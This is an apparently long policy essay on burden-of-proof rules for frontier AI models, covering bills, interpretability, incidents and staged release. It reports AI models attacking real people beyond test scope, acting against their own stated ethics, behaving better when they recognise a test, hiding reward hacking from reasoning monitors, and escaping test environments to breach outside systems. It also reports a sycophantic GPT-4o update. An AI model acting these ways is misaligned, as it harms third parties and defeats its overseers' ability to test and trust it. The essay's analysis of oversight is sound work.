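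The draft's prospects looked poor. President Trump said in September that the government's existing powers were sufficient, which suggested he wouldn't sign it. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company reportedly wanted mandatory public disclosures about risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. Semafor reported stricter plans from the left, including Senator Bernie Sanders's planned bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna's call for certification of new models.

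No federal law in force by early December 2026 contained any of these blocking powers.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The threatened harm would have to be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

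These thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Congress gave the FDA much the same task with supplements in 1994. The draft also appears weaker than Anthropic's June framework, under which a missing evaluation alone could justify a block.

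The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI noted that evaluators wouldn't need a license, and expected them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Weak audits would be a serious problem if Commerce relied on them to find out about danger. Nat Purser of the advocacy organization AVERI objected that the draft would override many state safety laws without creating federal rules that could be updated as AI changes.

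Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says that halting a model is a substantial power that needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. But he agrees that the standard shouldn't be so strict that the government can't stop a model when it has to. He says the bill's thresholds came from California law and that it's probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic also promised to revise the parts of the bill that override state law.

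Cimino compares the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He also points out that under workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer hears about the case. He thinks the government should be able to take down an AI model first and argue about it afterwards. This seems right for the first few weeks if the possible harm is irreversible, but the case for making Commerce persuade an independent court is stronger when an order could last for months.

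### The government stopped Fable anyway

Before the draft leaked, the Commerce Department had already shown that it could stop a model without this kind of proof. Earlier in 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. LawAI writes that in practice this forced Anthropic to revoke all public access. Presumably this was because export controls can restrict access for foreign users, and a public service can't easily identify them. A later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by December.

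The government didn't have to wait for a catastrophe or persuade a court first. The main export control statute also exempts such decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action. So even without a law that makes developers prove safety, the government can avoid the trap, depending on which power it uses.

But export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. These came after Fable's release, so they would have been too late if somebody had already misused it or if Anthropic had published its weights. Export controls would also do little about a dangerous model that a company's American staff were using internally. Outsiders had no agreed standard to check the decision against, either. LawAI says that whether the decision was wise depends on whom one believes about the vulnerability, and concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework. Mowshowitz thinks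 the episode permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology.

A new law could also take powers away. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc, though Cimino says it wouldn't replace export controls or other national security powers. Hashim argues the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The narrower power would come with written reasons, a set procedure and a chance for companies to respond, which Anthropic may value after what happened to Fable.

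### Proving a dangerous capability instead

A regulator could act on proof that a model can do something dangerous, even if it hasn't harmed anyone. If evaluators show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the regulator doesn't have to wait for somebody to make one. The FDA had no comparable test for ephedra's rare heart attacks and strokes.

An invented example illustrates how much this could achieve. Suppose developers want to release 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Tests reveal the danger in 30 of the 50, wrongly clear 5 and are inconclusive for the other 15. They clear 750 of the 950 safe models and are inconclusive for the other 200.

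| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must prove actual harm | 50 | 0 |
| The regulator must prove a dangerous capability | 20 | 0 |
| The developer must prove safety | 5 | 200 |

Changing what the regulator has to prove stops 30 dangerous releases without delaying any safe models. Moving the burden of persuasion to developers stops another 15 but delays 200 safe models, or about 13 for each additional dangerous release stopped. Shifting the burden is clearly worthwhile if the dangerous models could start a pandemic and the delays last a few months, but it may not be if the harm is much smaller or the delays never end.

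The capability test works only if evaluators see the model before release, so developers would still bear much of the burden of production. It also works better for some dangers than for others. Evaluators know roughly what to look for with biological weapons and hacking, though the methods are unsettled. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control.

### Asking the government for less proof

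Congress could also lower the government's standard of proof, but changing what Commerce has to prove can matter more. In an ordinary US civil case, the side with the burden of proof has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Under that standard, if Commerce had to show that a model will cause a catastrophe, a 40% chance wouldn't be enough. If it only had to show that the model poses a material risk, good evidence of a 1% chance might be enough.

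A very low standard would be much like requiring developers to prove safety. Suppose Commerce could block a model whenever it had reasonable grounds to think the chance of catastrophe might be above 1 in 1,000. Inconclusive tests would often be enough, because they can't rule out a risk that high. In the example, Commerce could then block the 15 dangerous models with inconclusive results, along with the 200 safe ones.

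The two rules would still differ when the regulator does nothing. If Commerce had time to examine only half of the models, the rest would go ahead under the low standard but would wait if developers had to prove safety. A regulator may also fail to act because of political pressure or excessive caution, as the unused emergency power over ephedra suggests. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. If the Secretary can't make the finding needed for a final order by then, the developer can resume.

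A law could require every covered model to wait until an independent evaluator had finished a set of tests, with a limited extension if the evaluator was late. The developer could then release the model unless the tests had revealed a dangerous capability. This would solve most of the regulator's problem without giving developers the full burden of persuasion. Developers could still release the 15 dangerous models with inconclusive results. For loss of control, which has no accepted test, most results may be inconclusive. If so, lawmakers would have to choose between allowing the release of nearly all covered models and holding nearly all of them back.

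## If no one understands how a model works, can it be presumed safe?

Letting a developer go ahead after an inconclusive test makes sense if people can reasonably presume that new models are safe. People presume that many other new things are safe. Nobody asks a bakery to prove that its new loaf isn't poisonous, because people have eaten similar bread for thousands of years. Drivers use a bridge on the day it opens because engineers understand steel and concrete well enough to calculate what it can carry.

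Advocates of the burden can argue that a new frontier model has neither advantage:

1. People can reasonably presume that something is safe only if they understand how it works or it has a long record of safe use.
2. Nobody understands how a frontier model works well enough to predict reliably what it will do.
3. A new frontier model has no long record.
4. So nobody can reasonably presume that a new frontier model is safe.

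The conclusion is modest, since the model may still be safe and good tests might show that it is. But each premise can be challenged.

### Why developers can't read their own models

A conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote. If a bank's software charges a customer twice, an engineer can find the faulty instruction, compare it with the specification and correct it.

A language model's behavior comes from its parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns one piece of text into the next. At first the numbers are random. A training program has the model predict the next word of a text, measures the error, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this a huge number of times. In later stages, it adjusts the parameters so that the model scores better on tasks such as writing working code.

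Engineers can check every line of the training program, but nobody chooses the individual parameters or writes down what each one should do. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' inner workings, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Unlike company secrecy, this problem also affects the developer, who can look up every parameter but doesn't know what most of them mean. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei explains that most of a model's artificial neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. An engineer who wants to stop a model from lying therefore can't just find the part that lies and delete it.

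Understanding also helps engineers generalize from tests. If a bridge holds 50 trucks, they can calculate what will happen with 60 or in a high wind. The developer of a model that answers 300 questions safely has no comparable way to calculate what the model will do with a very different question.

### Twenty-four safe flights

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which killed seven people. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any erosion, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA kept flying them. In a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote, Feynman wrote that the lack of a catastrophe so far was "no guarantee that it will not the next time" unless people completely understood the fault.

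NASA's flight record was also too short to be a good measure of the shuttle's risk. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

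An old model's safety record counts as evidence about its successor in everyday uses because, as a developer might argue, a new model is usually an improved version of an old one. The record is much less useful if the old model caused no harm only because it lacked the ability to.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured how often models tried to attack somebody outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles, rather than that the attack would be harmful or against the rules. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol delivered an attack in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%.

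The figure for GPT-6 Astra may not show how it behaves when it thinks the results it gets are real, because in 89% of runs it wrote that they were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models did better than an older one, so greater ability doesn't always mean worse behavior. But a developer that relied on GPT-5.5's record to predict its successors' behavior would have been wrong.

### What interpretability could do by late 2026

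Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that studies a model's internal computations. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from it that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case for safety.

A year later, Amodei was much more hopeful. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, in a medium-sized model. They could also trace some simple chains of reasoning. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they saw the feature for Dallas activate one for Texas, which then helped to activate one for Austin. In another experiment, one team planted a hidden flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

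But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be only 3%. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei expected a dependable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and worried that extremely powerful systems could arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

By 2026 some developers were using these tools to supplement their safety tests and to monitor models in use. However, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it was unclear how much the tools improved on simpler methods, such as observing what a model does.

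*Pando* (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internals help predict its decisions. An AI agent saw ten of the model's responses and had to predict what it would decide in new cases, sometimes with the tools. When the model explained its decisions honestly, an agent without the tools did at least as well as an agent with any of them. The tools helped only if they isolated the features that drove the decision, and most did not. This is discouraging because the researchers had designed the setting to favor the tools.

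In most successful experiments, researchers implant a hidden behavior in a model and then check whether a tool helps someone find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's success at this may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally in training, the kind a regulator would worry about most.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the most important failures. They also listed false confidence from partial understanding as a risk. So the second premise is well supported. Researchers know a lot about some parts of some models, but they can't inspect a frontier model and rule out dangerous behavior.

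### Asking the model instead

A developer that can't interpret a model's parameters can still read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This reasoning is often very informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to understanding their incident at all. But training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing without improving its behavior.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analyzed a small training run that penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning about "reward hacking", which means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly. Hacking-related language fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention, which someone monitoring only its reasoning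 would have missed, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

Google didn't release the model, and a single small run can't show how common the problem is. Still, in a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

AISI's results show that a model may do what it says is harmful, so asking it whether an act would be harmful can give a badly wrong prediction of what it will do. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

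The institute's researchers later replayed the worst case in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's earlier work and added facts indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the target. As they added more facts, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of scope, but when allowed to continue, it attacked just as often. In 3 of 25 runs, it continued even when the summary included an explicit instruction not to attack.

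In the replays, six of the seven models frequently went ahead with acts that, when asked, they answered would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of it in just three models. The experiments covered only hacking exercises, so the gap may be smaller in other kinds of work. But a regulator would be unwise to accept a model's good answers about ethics as proof that it will behave well on a long and difficult task.

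### Drugs that nobody understood

Regulators often approve drugs without knowing how they work. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still haven't settled why it helps. Thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects around 1960. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. Researchers didn't identify the protein involved in the birth defects until 2010, so for 12 years the FDA controlled a known danger without understanding its mechanism.

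These cases are a good objection to the view that a developer must explain how its model works before releasing it. Trials can partly take the place of understanding. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, doctors can be 95% confident that the true rate in similar patients is below about 1 in 1,000.

Drug law supports letting developers prove safety without explaining their models. But it doesn't presume that new drugs are safe, and an inconclusive trial keeps a drug off the market, so it doesn't support releasing a model when the tests are inconclusive.

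Testing also works better for drugs than for AI models. A drug has the same chemistry after approval as it had in the trial, whereas companies keep updating their models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes a proof that a model can pass every test of its outputs and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. A developer therefore can't assume that test results for one version apply to the next, although the proof doesn't show that most updates are dangerous.

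### Models can recognize a test

A bigger difference is that a model, unlike a drug, can sometimes recognize that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it does, the test results will overstate how safe it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 100 real cases, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes nine tests out of ten. It will misbehave in only 1 in 1,000 tests, so it has a 74% chance of passing 300 in a row, compared with 5% if it couldn't recognize tests. Running ten times as many tests would bring the chance back down to 5%, but if the model recognizes every test, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

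AISI ran into this difficulty when it tried to work out whether newer models were safer. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. However, Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement.

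Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes that its target is simulated may attack it because nobody can get hurt. AISI still recommends treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

More realistic tests would help, and so would tools that could show whether a model's good behavior depends on thinking that someone is watching. For now, drug regulators can trust a clean result more than AI regulators can. This weakens the objection from drugs, but AI tests can still be useful. If a model fails a test even though it might have recognized that it was being tested, the regulator has a strong reason to worry.

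### Employees are opaque too

Companies give employees keys, passwords and control of dangerous machinery even though nobody can read their minds. Employees also know when they are on probation and may behave better until it ends. It would be unfair to hold AI models to a standard of transparency that no human could meet.

This objection is stronger than the one about drugs, because people can recognize tests. But employers can draw on thousands of years of experience of how people behave, what tempts them and which threats deter them. A new employee is much like earlier ones in these ways, while a new model may differ from its predecessors in ways nobody expects. One dishonest employee can also do only limited damage alone, whereas a company may run a million copies of the same model, all with the same flaws.

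Even with people, the presumption of trust gets weaker as the stakes rise. The US military doesn't let anyone handle a nuclear weapon alone, however good their record. Applicants for security clearances bear the burden of persuasion, and officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so a completely trustworthy applicant can be denied because the evidence is unclear.

### Opacity is not evidence of danger

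The argument implies that when no one understands how a model works, there is less reason to be confident that it is safe, but not that this lack of understanding is itself evidence that the model is dangerous.

Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous. Learning that nobody understands how a particular model works shouldn't raise the estimated chance that it is dangerous above 2%, because nobody understands how the safe ones work either. The lack of understanding would be evidence of danger only if dangerous models were harder to understand than safe ones.

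Bad behavior in a test can be much stronger evidence than good behavior. If half of dangerous models would continue a harmful act in a certain test and only 1% of safe ones would, then seeing a model do it should raise the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 2% to about 50%. Engineers had this kind of evidence when they saw erosion in the shuttle's seals, which were not designed to erode.

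Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding as a source of risk in its own right. This is reasonable in one sense, because engineers find and fix fewer faults in a system they don't understand, so more faults probably remain. But this doesn't establish whether the remaining faults could cause a catastrophe or only minor errors.

Amodei points out that opacity also makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the most serious risks exist. So a lack of such evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a technology that people understand. But treating the lack of evidence as a sign of danger would go too far, because then no result could count in a model's favor.

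When no one understands how a model works, regulators mainly face a wider range of possible risk levels. A wider range is more likely to include levels both above and below the acceptable limit, so more cases will depend on who bears the burden of persuasion. The argument from opacity rebuts the developer's claim that new models deserve the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't show that the developer should lose when there is doubt. That also depends on how bad the possible harm is and what would be lost by a delay.

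The argument more directly supports putting the burden of production on developers, because someone has to find out how these models behave, and reading a specification isn't enough. It also supports asking for new evidence after major updates. It gives less support to requiring proof of safety before training, since researchers who can't explain a finished model probably can't predict how an untrained one will behave.

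A law shouldn't require developers to understand how their models work, because at present that would ban every frontier model. In 2025 Amodei opposed making interpretability tests compulsory because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. A limit on risk avoids this problem by letting developers use other evidence, such as tests showing that a model isn't capable of serious harm. Showing this gets harder as models become more capable. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect that developers will need fundamental research advances before they can show that a model isn't just pretending to behave well.

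Lawmakers can't use opacity to decide which models the law should cover. Even a small neural network that corrects spelling is opaque, and nobody needs to prove that it won't cause a catastrophe.

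## Does harm spread too fast to correct after release?

A regulator that can't tell in advance whether a model is dangerous could let people use it and step in if something goes wrong. Governments treat most consumer products this way. If a toaster overheats, a few owners complain, the maker recalls it, and most of the toasters never hurt anyone.

Advocates of proof before release reply that correcting harm after release works only when the harm appears slowly. A new toaster may take years to reach a million kitchens, but an AI company can move all its users to a new model in a day or two. OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If a new model seriously harmed one user in a million each week, it would harm 1,200 people a week.

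However, a large number of users also makes faults easier to notice. If 1% of victims complain, as in the ephedra example, a regulator that waits for ten complaints will act only after about 1,000 people have been hurt, regardless of how many people use the product. Reaching that point takes six days with 1.2 billion users and 19 years with a million. The larger user base leads to more harm only after the complaints arrive, when each further week of delay hurts another 1,200 people instead of one. So the argument depends on how quickly somebody can correct a model once the fault is known.

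### Five days of flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the early results over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

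The episode lasted about five days. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported 500 million active users. Nobody knows how many of them the flattery hurt, but if it hurt one in a million per week, the total would have been about 360, or about 6,500 if OpenAI had taken three months to respond.

An official review probably wouldn't have caught the fault, since OpenAI's own review didn't. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. A regulator relying on the same tests would probably have approved it too.

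A regulator could have caught the problem by asking for evidence about flattery, a risk OpenAI staff had been discussing for a while. It could also have made OpenAI wait until the company resolved its testers' doubts. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and testers will often have vague doubts about an update that turns out to be fine. OpenAI also expected this update to be fairly subtle, so a law that covered only new models would have missed it.

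### Sixteen days of Grok images

On December 29, 2025, the social network X began letting users alter photos of real people with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to an Independent report on Newswav. Use surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok's account posted between December 31 and January 8. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

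The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, put the total at about 3 million sexualized images, including more than 23,000 of children. The figure for children is less certain because the Center extrapolated it from 101 such images in a sample of 20,000.

X limited image creation to paying users on January 8. About a week later, when the feature had been available for about 16 days, it barred requests to Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, had reported by January 3 that a post from Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", though the chatbot may have written the post itself. On the lower estimate, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. At that rate, it made another million between that report and the first limit.

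Conger and colleagues found that the limits didn't apply to Grok's app or website. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted.

X could presumably have switched the feature off within hours, just as OpenAI did much of its repair in one night. But X had less reason to hurry. On January 6 its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o had also liked it. A company that looked only at how much people liked and used either product would have thought things were going well.

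Unlike the flattery, the Grok fault would have been very easy to find before release. A reviewer only had to give Grok a photo and ask it to undress the person. xAI's introduction of a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, noted by TechSpot, was also a warning. Outsiders measured the problem within a week of the launch. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyzed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

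X already had a legal duty to look for such dangers, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The duty to report risks did little good because X decided what the reports covered and could launch the feature without anyone's approval.

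Regulators were much slower than the companies. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October 2026 (Ofcom, 2026), and the European Commission hadn't concluded its own by early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. Better enforcement might make companies more careful next time, but a decision that takes most of a year comes too late to contain a fault that produces millions of images in nine days.

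Both cases show how long a correction can take when the company controls the model, though neither was the kind of catastrophe that requiring proof of safety is meant to prevent.

### Which models can a company recall?

A model that runs on its developer's own computers is easier to correct than almost any other product. A carmaker has to find the owners of a faulty car and persuade them to bring it in, and some never do. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for everyone without asking users to do anything.

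Nobody can roll back an open-weight model after release. Marketing AI Institute pointed out after the GPT-4o episode that OpenAI couldn't have rolled back the update if the model had been open source. The developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but the old one keeps working on every computer that has a copy.

Suppose a hosted model with 1.2 billion weekly users harms one in a million of them each week. If the company finds the fault after a week and takes another day to withdraw the model, it harms about 1,400 people. An open-weight model with the same fault and 12 million users harms 12 people a week. But if they keep using it for two years, it harms about 1,250, nearly as many as the hosted model with 100 times the users.

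This comparison overstates the problem with open-weight models when users dislike the fault, because most of them will install the repaired version. It understates the problem when the danger is misuse. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will keep the old version because it still helps, and the developer can't see what they are doing with it.

Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites research in which a few training examples were enough to make a model comply with harmful requests, and puts the cost at as little as $200. A test of the model as published is therefore weak evidence of what a criminal could do with it a week later. The developer would have to show that the model stays safe after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

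The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, because release is the last chance to prevent harm, though a national law can't stop foreign developers from publishing theirs. A company can usually fix or withdraw a hosted model, but that doesn't help if one user can do the harm before anybody notices. If a model gives a terrorist a usable plan for a biological weapon, the terrorist will still have it after the company withdraws the model. The ease of withdrawing hosted models is a good reason to let companies correct ordinary faults after release, but not to let them wait until then to find out whether a model can help start a pandemic.

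### Releasing a model in stages

A company can also reduce the harm by releasing a new model to a small share of its users first and watching what happens. This can work very well for moderately rare harms. If a model seriously harms one in a million users per week, a trial with 3 million users would cause about three serious harms in its first week, with a 95% chance of at least one. If the company notices and stops the trial then, about three people are hurt instead of 1,200. Premarket tests might never have found the fault, because testers can't easily imitate everything that 3 million people do.

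A trial with 10,000 users would be much less informative. It would have only about a 1% chance of producing a serious harm in a week, so finding none would be almost no evidence of safety.

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before launching it, and the trial made the company more confident in a bad decision because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A staged release works only if somebody looks for the right signs of harm and is willing to stop the release when they appear. That is a reason to send the results to a regulator or an independent evaluator as well as to the company's product team.

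Choosing the first users carefully makes a trial safer but less realistic. Reliable customers won't try to misuse the model, so the company doesn't learn what criminals will do with it. Unauthorized users may also get around the restrictions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Within days it was investigating a report that an unauthorized group had got in through an outside vendor (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Still, a company can cut off intruders using a hosted model, which it couldn't do if they had a copy of the weights.

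Developers of open-weight models can also release in stages, by first offering the model as a hosted service and publishing the weights months later. This wouldn't show what happens when people modify the model, but it would reveal many ordinary faults while the developer could still correct them.

### Harm before release

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in what was supposed to be a restricted environment, with the usual safeguards off. One of the models was unreleased, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber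 security incident*.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier, OpenAI had said it paused another unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

The news led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

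The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organizations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed them. So intrusions during private tests went undetected for up to about three months, whereas OpenAI took three days to recognize a problem with a model that half a billion people could complain about.

A requirement to prove safety before release wouldn't have prevented these incidents and could make similar ones more common. Developers would need to run more evaluations of dangerous capabilities to satisfy the regulator, and these incidents happened during such evaluations. A model can also be more dangerous in a test than after release, because developers switch off some safeguards to find out what it can do. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have blocked what happened.

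Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because its models had false information about where they were. This explanation is plausible for some of the runs but less reassuring about Opus 4.7, which recognized that its target was real and carried on. If the main failure was operational, that strengthens the case for checking test environments before developers use them.

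### Does European law cover a test?

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, order them to correct problems, and fine them up to 3% of annual turnover. Its AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them on the AI safety team, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

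The European Commission convened its scientific advisers on October 9 to discuss models escaping control. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

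The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both companies' incidents occurred during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, therefore thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply". He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent gets out by itself. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office won't police testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and adds that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

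*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the exemption has limits, and that researchers may fall under the Act when they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. This warning is about deliberate publication, so it doesn't settle what happens when a model gets out by accident.

The Commission's theory fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. The breach of Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, but in October the Commission was still asking whether the other incidents had affected any European organization. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

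Even if the Commission wins this argument, the law would apply to a test only after a model had escaped and affected somebody in Europe. A fine might make developers more careful, but they wouldn't have to show beforehand that a test was safe unless legislators added that requirement to the law.

### When the evidence should fall due

The Centre for Future Generations thinks governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build at all, and require safety guarantees before developers build any others. That would also address the risk of theft before release, though developers would have to give those guarantees before they had a model to test.

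However, developers can provide evidence about themselves at that stage. They can show how they will protect the weights, whether their test environments are really sealed, and who will watch the tests. Checking the environment's internet access would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It might not have prevented OpenAI's, because those models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Live monitoring could still have limited the damage.

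Developers who face deadlines at several stages don't need to write a new safety case for each one. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that developers in some industries write a safety case before they build a system and keep updating it. Their sketch for an AI model includes a margin for the improvement they expect from a year of better tools and prompts. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Developers could handle later updates the same way, with a full review only when an update might undermine the original argument.

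Developers should have to present evidence of safety before they take a step they can't reverse. They should provide evidence of containment and security before training, and update it before hazardous tests or wide internal use. Before opening a hosted model to the public, they should have to show that it can't give one user the means to cause a catastrophe. They can look for more ordinary faults through a staged release, as long as someone outside the company can order a halt.

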